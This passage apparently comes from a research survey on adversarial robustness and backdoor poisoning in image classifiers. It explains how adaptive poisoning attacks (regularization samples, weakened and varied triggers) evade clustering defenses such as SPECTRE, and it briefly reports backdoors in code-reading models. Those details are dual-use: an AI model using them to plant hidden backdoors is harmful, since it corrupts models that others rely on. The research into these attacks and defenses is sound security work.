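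Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied double masking to traffic signs, using the German benchmark on which the Princeton group had trained its classifier in 2018. With normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. Most signs differ mainly in a small symbol in the middle, which one mask can hide. In the smaller of the two networks they tested, masks at the edge caused error rates of about 3%, while the four masks over the centre caused error rates of 50% to 59%. With that network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask covers the digits.

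They then trained the networks on signs covered by random pairs of the defense's own masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the smaller network and 60.0% for a ResNet-50, while clean accuracy with the defense fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The true improvement over PatchCleanser is probably smaller, because the Princeton researchers had fine-tuned their classifiers on pictures with random squares blanked out, and Saxena and colleagues left this step out of their baseline. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already found that more careful training of this kind helps on ordinary photographs.

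Saxena and colleagues also attacked the signs with digital patches. Their defended ResNet-50 correctly classified 85.7% of the attacked signs, but they had designed the patches to fool the network without the masks. An attacker who accounted for the masks could probably lower that figure, though not below 60.0%.

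## 2021–2022: Synthetic images for training robust classifiers

A patch certificate guarantees a minimum accuracy for one system. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, had looked for the lowest error that any classifier could reach under attack. The error of trained networks was well above that limit. In 2021 Vikash Sehwag and others at Princeton tried to reduce it by generating extra training images.

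### The lowest possible error under attack

Suppose that an attacker can turn a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7 into the same altered picture. A classifier has to give the altered picture one label, so it must get at least one of the two originals wrong. Bhagoji and his coauthors looked for the way of pairing off two equally common classes that contains as many of these conflicts as possible. This is a case of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. A pair costs 0 if its two members conflict and 1 if they don't. If C is the lowest average cost of any pairing, then

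lowest possible error = ½ · (1 − C)

They proved that some classifier reaches this error exactly. Suppose each of eight pictures is described by a single number, with class A at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and class B at 2.5, 5, 6 and 7. If the attacker can shift each number by up to 0.5, pictures from different classes conflict when they are at most 1 apart. The B at 2.5 conflicts with the A at 2 and the A at 3, but it can pair with only one of them. That pair counts as 0 and the other three count as 1 each, so C is 3/4 and the lowest possible error is 1/8. A classifier that labels everything below 4 as A and everything above 4 as B reaches that error, because it gets only the B at 2.5 wrong.

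They also solved the case in which each class follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 1 and centres at −2 and 2, the best classifier is wrong 2.3% of the time. Shifts of up to 1 raise its error to 15.9%, and shifts of up to 2 raise it to 50%, no better than guessing.

When there are many features, the best classifier under attack may not be the best one without an attack, even for someone who knows the data perfectly. With 400 independent weak features added to the example, each with centres at −0.1 and 0.1 and the same standard deviation, a classifier that uses every feature is wrong only 0.2% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.1 makes the weak ones useless and raises that classifier's error to 9.0%. A classifier that ignores the weak features has an error of only 2.9% under the same attack, but its error without an attack is 2.3% rather than 0.2%.

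To compute the limit for real images, the researchers took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured the distance between every image in one class and every image in the other, then used a standard matching program to find the optimal pairing. They also attacked adversarially trained networks on the same images. The networks' errors were above the limit, and the gap grew with the size of the permitted change, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging at a Euclidean change of about 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST. Yet the CIFAR-10 classes were farther apart, since it took a much larger change to raise the theoretical limit to 50%. Overlap between the classes therefore can't explain why training failed so early on CIFAR-10.

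When the threat model instead limited the change to each brightness value, the lowest possible error was almost always zero. On CIFAR-10, it stayed at zero up to a change of about 51 on the 255-point scale, more than six times the usual limit of 8. That result is probably optimistic, because 4,000 pictures contain fewer conflicts than all the pictures a classifier might be given. Bhagoji later extended the method to more than two classes and to the loss that networks minimize in training, and still found a large gap between trained networks and the optimum.

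### Why robust training needs more data

Song's privacy study had shown that adversarially trained networks resist attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new ones. The usual remedy for this gap is more training data.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved for a simple model of data that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm or network. In their model, the classes are bell curves in d dimensions, and the learner must estimate their centres. A learner with few examples gives many features slightly wrong weights. These errors mostly cancel out on an ordinary input, but an attacker can shift each feature so that they add up. In the setting they studied, the number of examples needed for ordinary learning stays fixed as d grows, while the number needed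 for robust learning grows roughly as the square root of d. The 2019 Princeton paper made this result more precise by deriving the exact lowest error for any number of examples.

The number of extra examples that robust learning needs depends on the data. Bhagoji and his coauthors had shown that, for linear classifiers, the learning-theory guarantees that hold for any data require no more examples with an attacker than without one. Adding data also does not always help. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the gap in performance between a robust model and a standard one.

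On photographs, more data usually did help. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that the additional pictures don't need labels. A network can learn to give a picture and its altered versions the same answer even when the right answer isn't known. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 real pictures to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set and reached a robust accuracy (the share of test pictures classified correctly under attack) of 59.5%. For many tasks, though, collecting so many suitable pictures is difficult and expensive.

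### From generated pictures to real ones

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, replaced the additional real pictures with generated ones. They first asked when robustness on generated pictures would carry over to real ones. They defined the robustness of a classifier h on a set of pictures as the average distance from each picture to the nearest one that h mislabels, and proved that

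| robustness on generated pictures − robustness on real pictures | ≤ W

Here W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. Each generated image is paired with a real image of the same class so that the pairs are as close together as possible, and W is the average distance within the pairs.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose a generated cat picture is 0.3 away from its real partner, and an attacker can fool the classifier by changing the real picture by 0.8. An attacker who starts from the generated picture could first change it into the real one and then make the same change, so the nearest mistake is at most 1.1 from where they started. The same argument works in the other direction, and averaging over all the pairs gives the bound. If a classifier has an average robustness of 1.0 on generated pictures and W is 0.3, its average robustness on real pictures is at least 0.7.

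With more generated pictures, a classifier's robustness on its training set better predicts its robustness on new generated pictures, but W stays the same. The researchers also proved that, for any classifier, some set of generated pictures makes the gap as large as the bound allows. They left open whether classifiers produced by actual training do much better. The bound concerns average distances, so it doesn't directly limit robust accuracy for changes of a fixed size.

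### Choosing a generator with the ARC score

W is hard to estimate from samples of high-dimensional images. Generators can also be compared by the error rate of a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated images from real ones, with more errors indicating a better generator. This test barely separated good generators from bad ones, because a standard ResNet-18 discriminator was right at least 98% of the time on every generator the researchers tried.

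Their solution was to let an attacker alter each picture by up to ε before the discriminator sees it. As ε increases, the accuracy of even the best discriminator falls to 50%, and it falls faster when the generated pictures are close to the real ones. The ARC score is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line:

ARC = ∫ ( best discriminator accuracy at ε − ½ ) dε, from ε = 0 to ∞

A lower score suggests a better generator. They estimated the score by training a separate discriminator on adversarial examples for each of several values of ε.

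They tested ARC on seven generators, all trained on CIFAR-10. One of them, DDPM, is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. The other six are generative adversarial networks, which learn to make pictures that a discriminator can't tell from real ones. For each generator, the researchers trained a classifier on a million generated pictures and no real ones, then attacked it on real test pictures. They compared ARC with three existing measures, including the most common one, FID, which compares statistics of the features that a standard network extracts from real and generated pictures.

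| Generator | Robust accuracy on real pictures | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

ARC ranked all seven generative models correctly. FID ranked StyleGAN first and was off by an average of 1.7 places. The DDPM images trained a more robust classifier than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which gave 48.7% robust accuracy. The DDPM set was twenty times as large, however, and a classifier trained on the real images had labeled it.

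The theory behind ARC is weaker than this ranking suggests. Sehwag and his coauthors proved that W is at least four times ARC, so a high score means the generated pictures are far from the real ones, but a low score doesn't mean they are close. The evidence for choosing a generator by its low score is the experiment with seven generators on one dataset.

### Training on both kinds of picture

The training method, called PORT, combines adversarial training on real and generated pictures:

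minimize over θ: γ · [ average adversarial loss on real pictures ] + (1 − γ) · [ average adversarial loss on generated pictures ]

The researchers set γ to 0.4 after trying ten values. Each batch was half real and half generated images, so training took twice as long as usual regardless of how many images were generated. For CIFAR-10, they used a discriminator trained on adversarial examples to select the 10 million most realistic images from 15 million generated by a DDPM. Compared with random selection, this raised robust accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points against attacks limited in how much they could change each brightness value, and by 0.4 to 0.7 points against attacks limited in the Euclidean length of the change. Generating the images took the most computing time, about a day per million CIFAR-10 images on four graphics cards.

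The table gives robust accuracy with and without generated pictures. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and AFHQ contains animal faces.

| Dataset | Largest change per value (of 255) | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8 | 48.7% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 8 | 53.1% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| CelebA | 8 | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| AFHQ | 8 | 84.3% | 86.5% |
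| ImageNet, reduced to 64 pixels square | 2 | 28.1% | 28.4% |

Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 87.0% for the larger CIFAR-10 network. That network did slightly better than Carmon and colleagues did with half a million additional real pictures. But the 7.5-point gain is over the same network trained without generated pictures. A network nearly six times as large had already reached 57.2% without additional data, so the record in that category rose by only 3.4 points. On CIFAR-100, the gain over the best earlier method was about one point.

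The method hardly helped on ImageNet, perhaps because the researchers added only 400,000 generated images to the 1.2 million real ones in the training set. The choice of generator mattered most on CIFAR-10, where StyleGAN images lowered the larger network's robust accuracy from 53.1% to 52.5%. On CelebA and ImageNet, diffusion models beat the best generative adversarial networks by 0.3 points or less.

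Generated pictures also improved certified robustness. The researchers used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common label. If one label wins by a large enough margin, provably no change below a certain Euclidean length can alter the result. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 58.6% to 66.2%, compared with 63.8% when the same method used 500,000 additional real pictures. The certificates covered changes of up to 2 in each brightness value, a quarter of the limit in the attack tests.

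### RobustBench and its fixed set of attacks

Testing a classifier with attacks gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might succeed more often. By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and many of the defenses they proposed were weaker than claimed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests every defense in the same way. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal were co-authors, and Sehwag later helped build JailbreakBench, a similar benchmark for jailbreaks.

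The threat model is fixed for each leaderboard. The attacker has white-box access, and on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard can change each brightness value by up to 8 on the 255-point scale. The test is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein had introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks in order, each on the pictures that withstood the ones before:

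1. Projected gradient descent on the usual loss, with a step size that adjusts itself.
2. The same search with a loss based on differences between the network's raw scores, which doesn't change if a defense multiplies all the scores by a constant.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that needs no gradients.

Some defenses make one of these attacks fail badly, but another usually works. None of the attacks needs tuning, so researchers can't make their own defense look strong by choosing poor attack settings.

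Tramèr and colleagues had concluded the same year that no fixed set of attacks could replace an attack designed for each defense. RobustBench deals with this partly by excluding the defenses most likely to mislead standard attacks. A defense must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same answer every time, and not run an optimization while classifying. These rules exclude most of the tricks for obscuring gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had exposed in 2018, but they also exclude some sound methods, such as randomized smoothing.

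The leaderboard also has a column for the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved, and anyone can submit an adaptive attack. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack brings robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below what the white-box attacks reached. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should not do better than attacks that do, and such a result suggests that the gradients are misleading. Croce and his coauthors added the warning after testing a defense by Xiao and colleagues, who had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack found 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times cut this to 7.4%.

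The team also had enough robust networks to check Song's finding that robust training leaks membership information. The results were mixed. Some robust networks leaked less than an ordinary one, and leakage depended mainly on the gap between training and test accuracy, which newer training methods had reduced. Generated pictures might reduce it further, although the generator learned from the private pictures.

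### Better generators and more computing power

Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues at DeepMind posted a similar method in March 2021, a month before Sehwag's team. They used a much larger network and a million generated images, and reached 64.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), also from DeepMind, attributed the benefit to the greater variety of generated images. The basic idea was therefore not unique to Princeton, but Sehwag's team added the bound, the ARC score and the certified results.

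Later work raised robust accuracy further. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model and reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, ahead of methods that used additional real images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trained on 300 million generated images and reached 74% on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. Both teams measured image quality by FID, not by ARC.

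*VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust networks are still substantially less accurate on ordinary images than standard networks, especially on CIFAR-100, although the gap has narrowed. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports another use for diffusion models, finding that adversarial training works better when the classifier also learns to match a diffusion model's internal representations.

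Bartoldson and colleagues doubted that scale alone could solve the problem. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted the loss with

L = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. Better generated pictures lower B and E. Even with perfect pictures, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. This is a very long extrapolation from a best network that took a little over 10²¹.

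In a small study, they also showed people pictures altered to fool that network, and estimated that people's accuracy levels off near 90% too. The attack had changed about a tenth of the pictures so much that their original labels no longer fit. The 2019 calculation counts the original label as correct whatever the altered picture looks like. This is why its limit, under which changes of this size need not cause any errors on the two CIFAR-10 classes tested, only seems to conflict with the 90% estimate. To reach zero error, a classifier might have to label a picture "horse" when people no longer see a horse in it.

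## 2022: Backdoor attacks that hide in a model's internal representations

Adversarial training offers little protection against a backdoor such as the yellow square on the stop sign, because the square changes its corner of the picture far more than that training allows for. By 2022, the best-known backdoor defenses tried to find the planted samples and delete them. They relied on a pattern researchers had seen in many attacks, where a network trained on poisoned data separates the planted samples from the clean ones in its internal representations. Xiangyu Qi, Tinghao Xie and others in Mittal's group asked whether an attacker who knew about this pattern could prevent it.

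### Why poisoned samples form a cluster

An image classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers, called the picture's latent representation. The last layer then computes each label's score as a weighted sum of those numbers. In the small network used for most of the Princeton results, the list has 64 numbers. Two speed-limit signs usually get similar lists because the network finds the same features in both.

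A backdoored network gives a stop sign with a yellow square the same label as a real speed limit sign, but for a different reason. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) explained in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that the network detects the features of a stop sign together with the trigger, and that this difference shows in its last hidden layer. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) suggested in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training would widen the difference, because the trigger predicts the label by itself and a strong response to it helps the network classify the training data.

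Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, measured how much a trigger's effect depends on the image carrying it. They added a trigger to 200 pictures of one kind of German traffic sign, 0.5% of the training set, and labeled them all as another kind. With the trigger present, the network misread 99.6% of signs of the first kind and 54.6% of signs across all kinds, although it had seen the trigger on only one kind in training. When the researchers put the trigger on random images that belonged to no class, the network gave 98.7% of them the attacker's label. It had learned a separate rule for the trigger that depended little on the rest of the picture.

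### Four ways to find the cluster

The defenses all start by training a network on the suspect data and computing the latent representation of every training picture. They then examine the pictures under each label, remove the suspicious ones and train a new network on the rest.

Spectral Signature, by Tran and colleagues, looks for the direction in which the representations under one label vary most. Write r for a picture's representation, r̄ for the average under that label and v for the direction of greatest variation. The picture's score is

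score = ( (r − r̄) · v )²

and the defense removes the pictures with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have planted. Suppose a label has 950 clean pictures and 50 poisoned ones. Along the trigger's direction, the clean pictures are centred on 0 and the poisoned ones on 10, each with a variance of 1. The variance of the whole set in that direction is 5.75, so the direction stands out. The average is 0.5, so a typical clean picture scores about 0.25 and a typical poisoned one about 90. Removing the 75 highest scores deletes all the poison and 25 clean pictures.

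If only 5 of the 1,000 pictures are poisoned, the variance in the trigger's direction is about 1.5, and harmless variation in another direction may well be larger. Tran and colleagues proved that the method works when the squared distance between the two centres is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. This guarantee requires the centres to be about 11 standard deviations apart when 5% of the pictures are poisoned, and about 35 when 0.5% are.

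Activation Clustering, by Chen and colleagues, reduces each representation to a few numbers and splits the pictures under each label into two clusters. The splitting method always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the defense needs a further test. The simplest test compares the clusters' sizes. Clean pictures tend to split about evenly, while poisoned ones form a small cluster of their own. Another test uses the silhouette score. For each picture, let a be its average distance from the others in its cluster and b its average distance from those in the other cluster. The picture's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), and a high average means the clusters are well separated. The defender can also train a new network without the suspicious cluster and see how it labels those pictures. If the new network labels most of the supposed speed limit signs "stop", they were probably stop signs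 with a trigger.

Tang and colleagues got around this method before they proposed their own. Their attack, TaCT, works only on pictures from one source class. Besides mislabeled pictures from that class, the attacker adds "cover" pictures from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network's output therefore has to depend on both the trigger and the kind of sign. When mislabeled pictures made up 2% of the training set and cover pictures 0.1%, the attack succeeded on 97% of signs from the source class, while the trigger changed the label of only 12.1% of other signs. In a two-dimensional view of the representations, the poisoned and clean pictures now overlapped.

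Their defense, SCAn, treats each representation as the sum of two parts. In face recognition, one part depends on who the person is and the other on things like pose and lighting. SCAn assumes that the second part varies in the same way for every label and learns this variation from a small set of trusted pictures. For each label, it tests whether two centres fit the representations better than one. If the improvement is large enough, the label probably contains pictures from two different classes.

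The strongest of the four is *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021). It estimates how the clean pictures vary, using statistics that a few bad samples can't distort much. It then rescales the representations so that the clean pictures vary equally in every direction. In the example with 5 poisoned pictures, a variance of 1.5 becomes noticeable once every other direction has a variance of 1. Hayase and colleagues claimed that SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor in every one of their benchmark attacks that had succeeded.

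### Making the network look past the trigger

There were already signs that poisoned pictures don't always separate from clean ones in a model's representations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test on 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, in which Spectral Signature could flag 135. For most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned pictures, and it never caught as many as half. Other attackers had deliberately removed the separation, but they controlled the whole training process and could train the network to give poisoned and clean pictures similar representations.

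Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) gave their attacker much less power in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, which appeared at ICLR in 2023. The attacker can alter a small part of the training data, and the victim then trains a network from scratch. The Princeton researchers named the assumption behind the four defenses "latent separability" and, as Song and Mittal had done with privacy defenses, designed attacks against other people's methods.

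Their attack makes three changes to ordinary backdoor poisoning. The first concerns the labels. The attacker puts a trigger on pictures drawn at random from all the classes, but mislabels only some of them:

label of a trigger-bearing picture = target label t with probability 1 − η, or its true label y with probability η

The paper calls the mislabeled pictures payload samples and the others regularization samples. In the traffic-sign example, some stop signs with a yellow square get the label "speed limit", while other stop signs and yield signs with the same square keep their own labels. A network that labels every picture with the square "speed limit" gets the second group wrong. To fit both groups, the network has to combine the trigger with other details of the picture, so the representations of poisoned pictures should look more like those of clean ones.

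This also weakens the backdoor, since many training examples now teach the network to ignore the trigger. The attacker makes up for it by using a weaker trigger in the training data than in the final attack. The version called Adaptive-Blend lays a faint image of Hello Kitty over each picture. If a pixel's brightness is x and the corresponding pixel in the trigger has brightness T, the altered brightness is

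x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · T

with α at 0.15 in training and 0.2 in the attack. A pixel of 100 under a trigger pixel of 200 becomes 115 in training and 120 in the attack. The attacker also cuts the trigger into 16 pieces and uses a random half of them on each training picture, but uses all 16 in the attack. The final trigger is therefore stronger than any that the network learned to ignore. Xinyun Chen and colleagues had used weakened triggers in 2017 to hide poisoned pictures from people inspecting the data.

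The third change is variety, which comes from drawing a different half of the pieces each time. Poisoned pictures with different triggers should scatter more widely in the representation space, making them harder to pick out as one cluster. The other version, Adaptive-Patch, uses four small patches. Each training picture gets one of them, partly transparent, and the attacker applies two at full strength in the final attack.

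The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and 150 payload samples, or 0.3% of the training set. For Adaptive-Blend, η is 1/2, so the attacker adds the trigger to 300 pictures, and 150 of them keep their true labels. For Adaptive-Patch, η is 2/3, so the attacker adds the trigger to 450 pictures, and 300 of them keep their true labels. All 150 payload samples carry the same label, so they make up about 3% of the pictures with that label.

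### What the defenses removed

Qi and colleagues compared their two attacks with six earlier ones. BadNet stamps a small patch on each picture, and Blend is the non-adaptive version of Adaptive-Blend. ISSBA and Dynamic use a different trigger for every picture. The clean-label attack poisons only pictures that already belong to the target class, so their labels look right. The table shows the share of the 150 payload samples that each defense removed, averaged over three runs.

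| Attack | Success, no defense | Spectral Signature | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 1.6% |
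| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE provides the clearest evidence that the adaptive attacks evade detection, because it removed at least 96% of the poison in each earlier attack but almost none in the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks still worked after the victim had cleaned the data and retrained. Activation Clustering also removed none of the adaptive poison, but this is weaker evidence because it missed ordinary Blend and ISSBA entirely. SCAn's result against Adaptive-Blend is also weaker evidence. The networks with the adaptive backdoors labeled about 91.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 92.0% for networks trained without poison, so the victim would hardly notice the difference.

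The silhouette scores are consistent with this. When the researchers treated poisoned and clean pictures under the target label as two clusters, the scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.47 for the earlier attacks, but were 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch.

The adaptive attacker alters more pictures in total, which could make the comparison seem unfair, so Qi and colleagues gave each of the earlier attacks 300 altered pictures, the same total as Adaptive-Blend. SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of the poison. The researchers also trained with and without routine flips and crops of the pictures and reported whichever result was better for the defender.

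### Which parts the attack needs

SPECTRE still caught 84% of ordinary Blend's poison when the attack used only 50 poisoned samples, so planting less poison was not enough to evade detection. The next table shows the results when the researchers left out parts of Adaptive-Blend.

| Version | Success, no defense | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularization samples, but the full trigger throughout | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
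| Weaker, varied triggers, but no regularization samples | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Complete attack | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Removing the regularization samples leaves the backdoor strong but easy to find. If the special triggers are removed instead, the backdoor is weak even before anyone looks for it. Those triggers are both weakened and varied, and the experiment removed both properties at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

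The number of regularization samples also affects how easily the attack is detected and how often it succeeds. With 150 payload samples, adding 50 regularization samples lowered SPECTRE's detection rate from 67.3% to 45.3%, and adding 200 lowered it to zero. Adding more than that weakened the attack further without making it harder to detect. With 450, the attack succeeded only 56.5% of the time even without a defense.

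TaCT's cover images serve much the same purpose as regularization samples, so Qi and colleagues tested whether TaCT would escape SPECTRE if it also used the four patches from Adaptive-Patch. SPECTRE still removed 90% to 99.3% of the poison samples. This is probably because TaCT lets the network learn a simple rule that images from the source class get the target label when they contain the trigger. The Princeton attack has no such rule because the images that keep their correct labels despite containing a trigger are randomly chosen.

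They also added regularization samples to M-Way, another team's attack for federated learning, which already used different triggers in training and in use. The share of poisoned samples that SPECTRE caught fell from 64% to 10%, and the attack's success rate after cleaning rose from 2.4% to 62.5%. The labeling rule therefore also helps with triggers that the group did not design for it.

### Where the attack fails

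The attacker has to plant the right amount of poison. With 50 payload samples, Adaptive-Blend succeeded only 18.1% of the time. With 1,000, the defenses began to find the poison again, because that many pictures with the same pattern train the network to respond strongly to it, whatever the other labels are.

Some separation between poisoned and clean pictures also remains in the main experiments. When the researchers trained a linear classifier on pictures labeled as poisoned or clean, the two groups still differed, though much less than in ordinary attacks. A defender doesn't have those labels, but a better method might find the difference without them. Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker who controls only the data can remove the difference completely.

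Some kinds of defense still work against the attack, at least in part. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that makes the network give every picture the same label, then trains the network to ignore it. It cut Adaptive-Patch's success rate to 2.2%, but left Adaptive-Blend's at 72.4%. A method that retrains the network with help from a cleaner copy cut both rates to below 20%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to about 81%.

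Results on other data were mixed. On the German traffic signs, SPECTRE removed none of the adaptive poison, but it also removed none of the poison from Blend, Dynamic and TaCT, so its failure isn't evidence that the adaptive design worked. The comparison is clearer on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, where SPECTRE removed all of the poison from ordinary Blend and none from Adaptive-Blend.

The biggest qualification to the first paper's result came from the group's next paper, *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022). It repeated the tests with a standard ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million weights, compared with about 270,000 in the first paper's ResNet-20. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE now caught 77.8% of Adaptive-Patch's poison and 90.2% of Adaptive-Blend's, while wrongly flagging 2% of clean pictures. The paper's plots show that the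 larger network separates Adaptive-Blend's poison much more clearly. A defender can choose which network to use for cleaning the data, so part of the first paper's result depends on a poor choice of network.

Even with the larger network, two of the other defenses, Activation Clustering and SCAn, still caught nothing from either adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, although SCAn had caught 93.1% of ordinary Blend's poison. On the traffic signs, SPECTRE caught 98.7% of ordinary Blend's poison but none of Adaptive-Blend's or Adaptive-Patch's. It also missed TaCT and WaNet, an attack that warps pictures slightly, though neither was designed to beat it. These results led the group to confusion training, in which the defender interferes with training to separate poisoned samples from clean ones.

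### Every defense assumes something

Other researchers have also found that the separation does not always appear. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on an attack against distillation, which compresses a training set into a few artificial pictures. SPECTRE could separate the poisoned data in a set of house-number pictures but not in CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on a third set never exceeded 50%.

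In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues at MIT (2023) argued that the problem isn't specific to any one method, because nothing in a data set marks a trigger as artificial. The team included Mądry, a co-author of Spectral Signature. To show this, they pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures tended to answer "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. But pictures of cats in hats are plausible, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag them.

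An attacker may not need to alter the training data to exploit a backdoor. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a network classify it as "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that antlers similarly trigger the label "deer" on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that Activation Clustering could not distinguish datasets containing such natural backdoors from clean ones.

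Khaddaj and colleagues concluded that a detector must assume something about the data or the attack, and that an attacker can exploit each assumption by violating it. They cite the Princeton attack as the example of violating latent separability. A defense that assumes a small trigger fails against a large but natural-looking one, such as a hat. Some defenses assume that poisoned samples don't improve accuracy on clean data, and correctly labeled poison can get past them. Others guarantee that a limited number of altered samples can't change the result, but they require every useful feature to appear in many training images, and some useful features in real data sets are rare.

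They proposed a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be a network's average output on pictures with some feature, such as a hat, when exactly k training pictures had that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. An effective trigger must be strong at some k, because the network ignores it when there are no poisoned samples and obeys it when there are enough. To estimate these effects, the team trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. They then searched for the group of training pictures that most strengthened the network's response to one another, and removed the pictures that turned up most often.

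They tested their method on eight versions of standard attacks. In every version, it raised the poisoned network's accuracy on pictures with the trigger to at least 83%, while lowering accuracy on pictures without the trigger by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In one version, it raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 19.9% to 85.1%. SPECTRE raised it only to 20.2%, even though the attack was not designed to hide. SPECTRE had removed nearly all the poison from ordinary attacks in the Princeton tests, so its performance depends heavily on the network, the trigger and the settings.

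The new assumption can fail too. When 5% of the training set was poisoned, half of the set already contained so many examples of the trigger that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was zero. The researchers had to train on smaller samples to detect it. Their experiments didn't include the Princeton attacks, which would be a harder test because many of the pictures with the trigger in those attacks train the network not to give the target label. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, a defense has no basis for singling out the trigger, since the natural feature would make a better backdoor. That is a fair point about what data alone can reveal, but an attack that uses the second-strongest feature could still go undetected.

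Researchers still use the clustering defenses. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the oldest of them to models that read program code. Every attack tested on those models in the paper could succeed 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

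## 2022–2024: Detecting poisoned samples by confusion training

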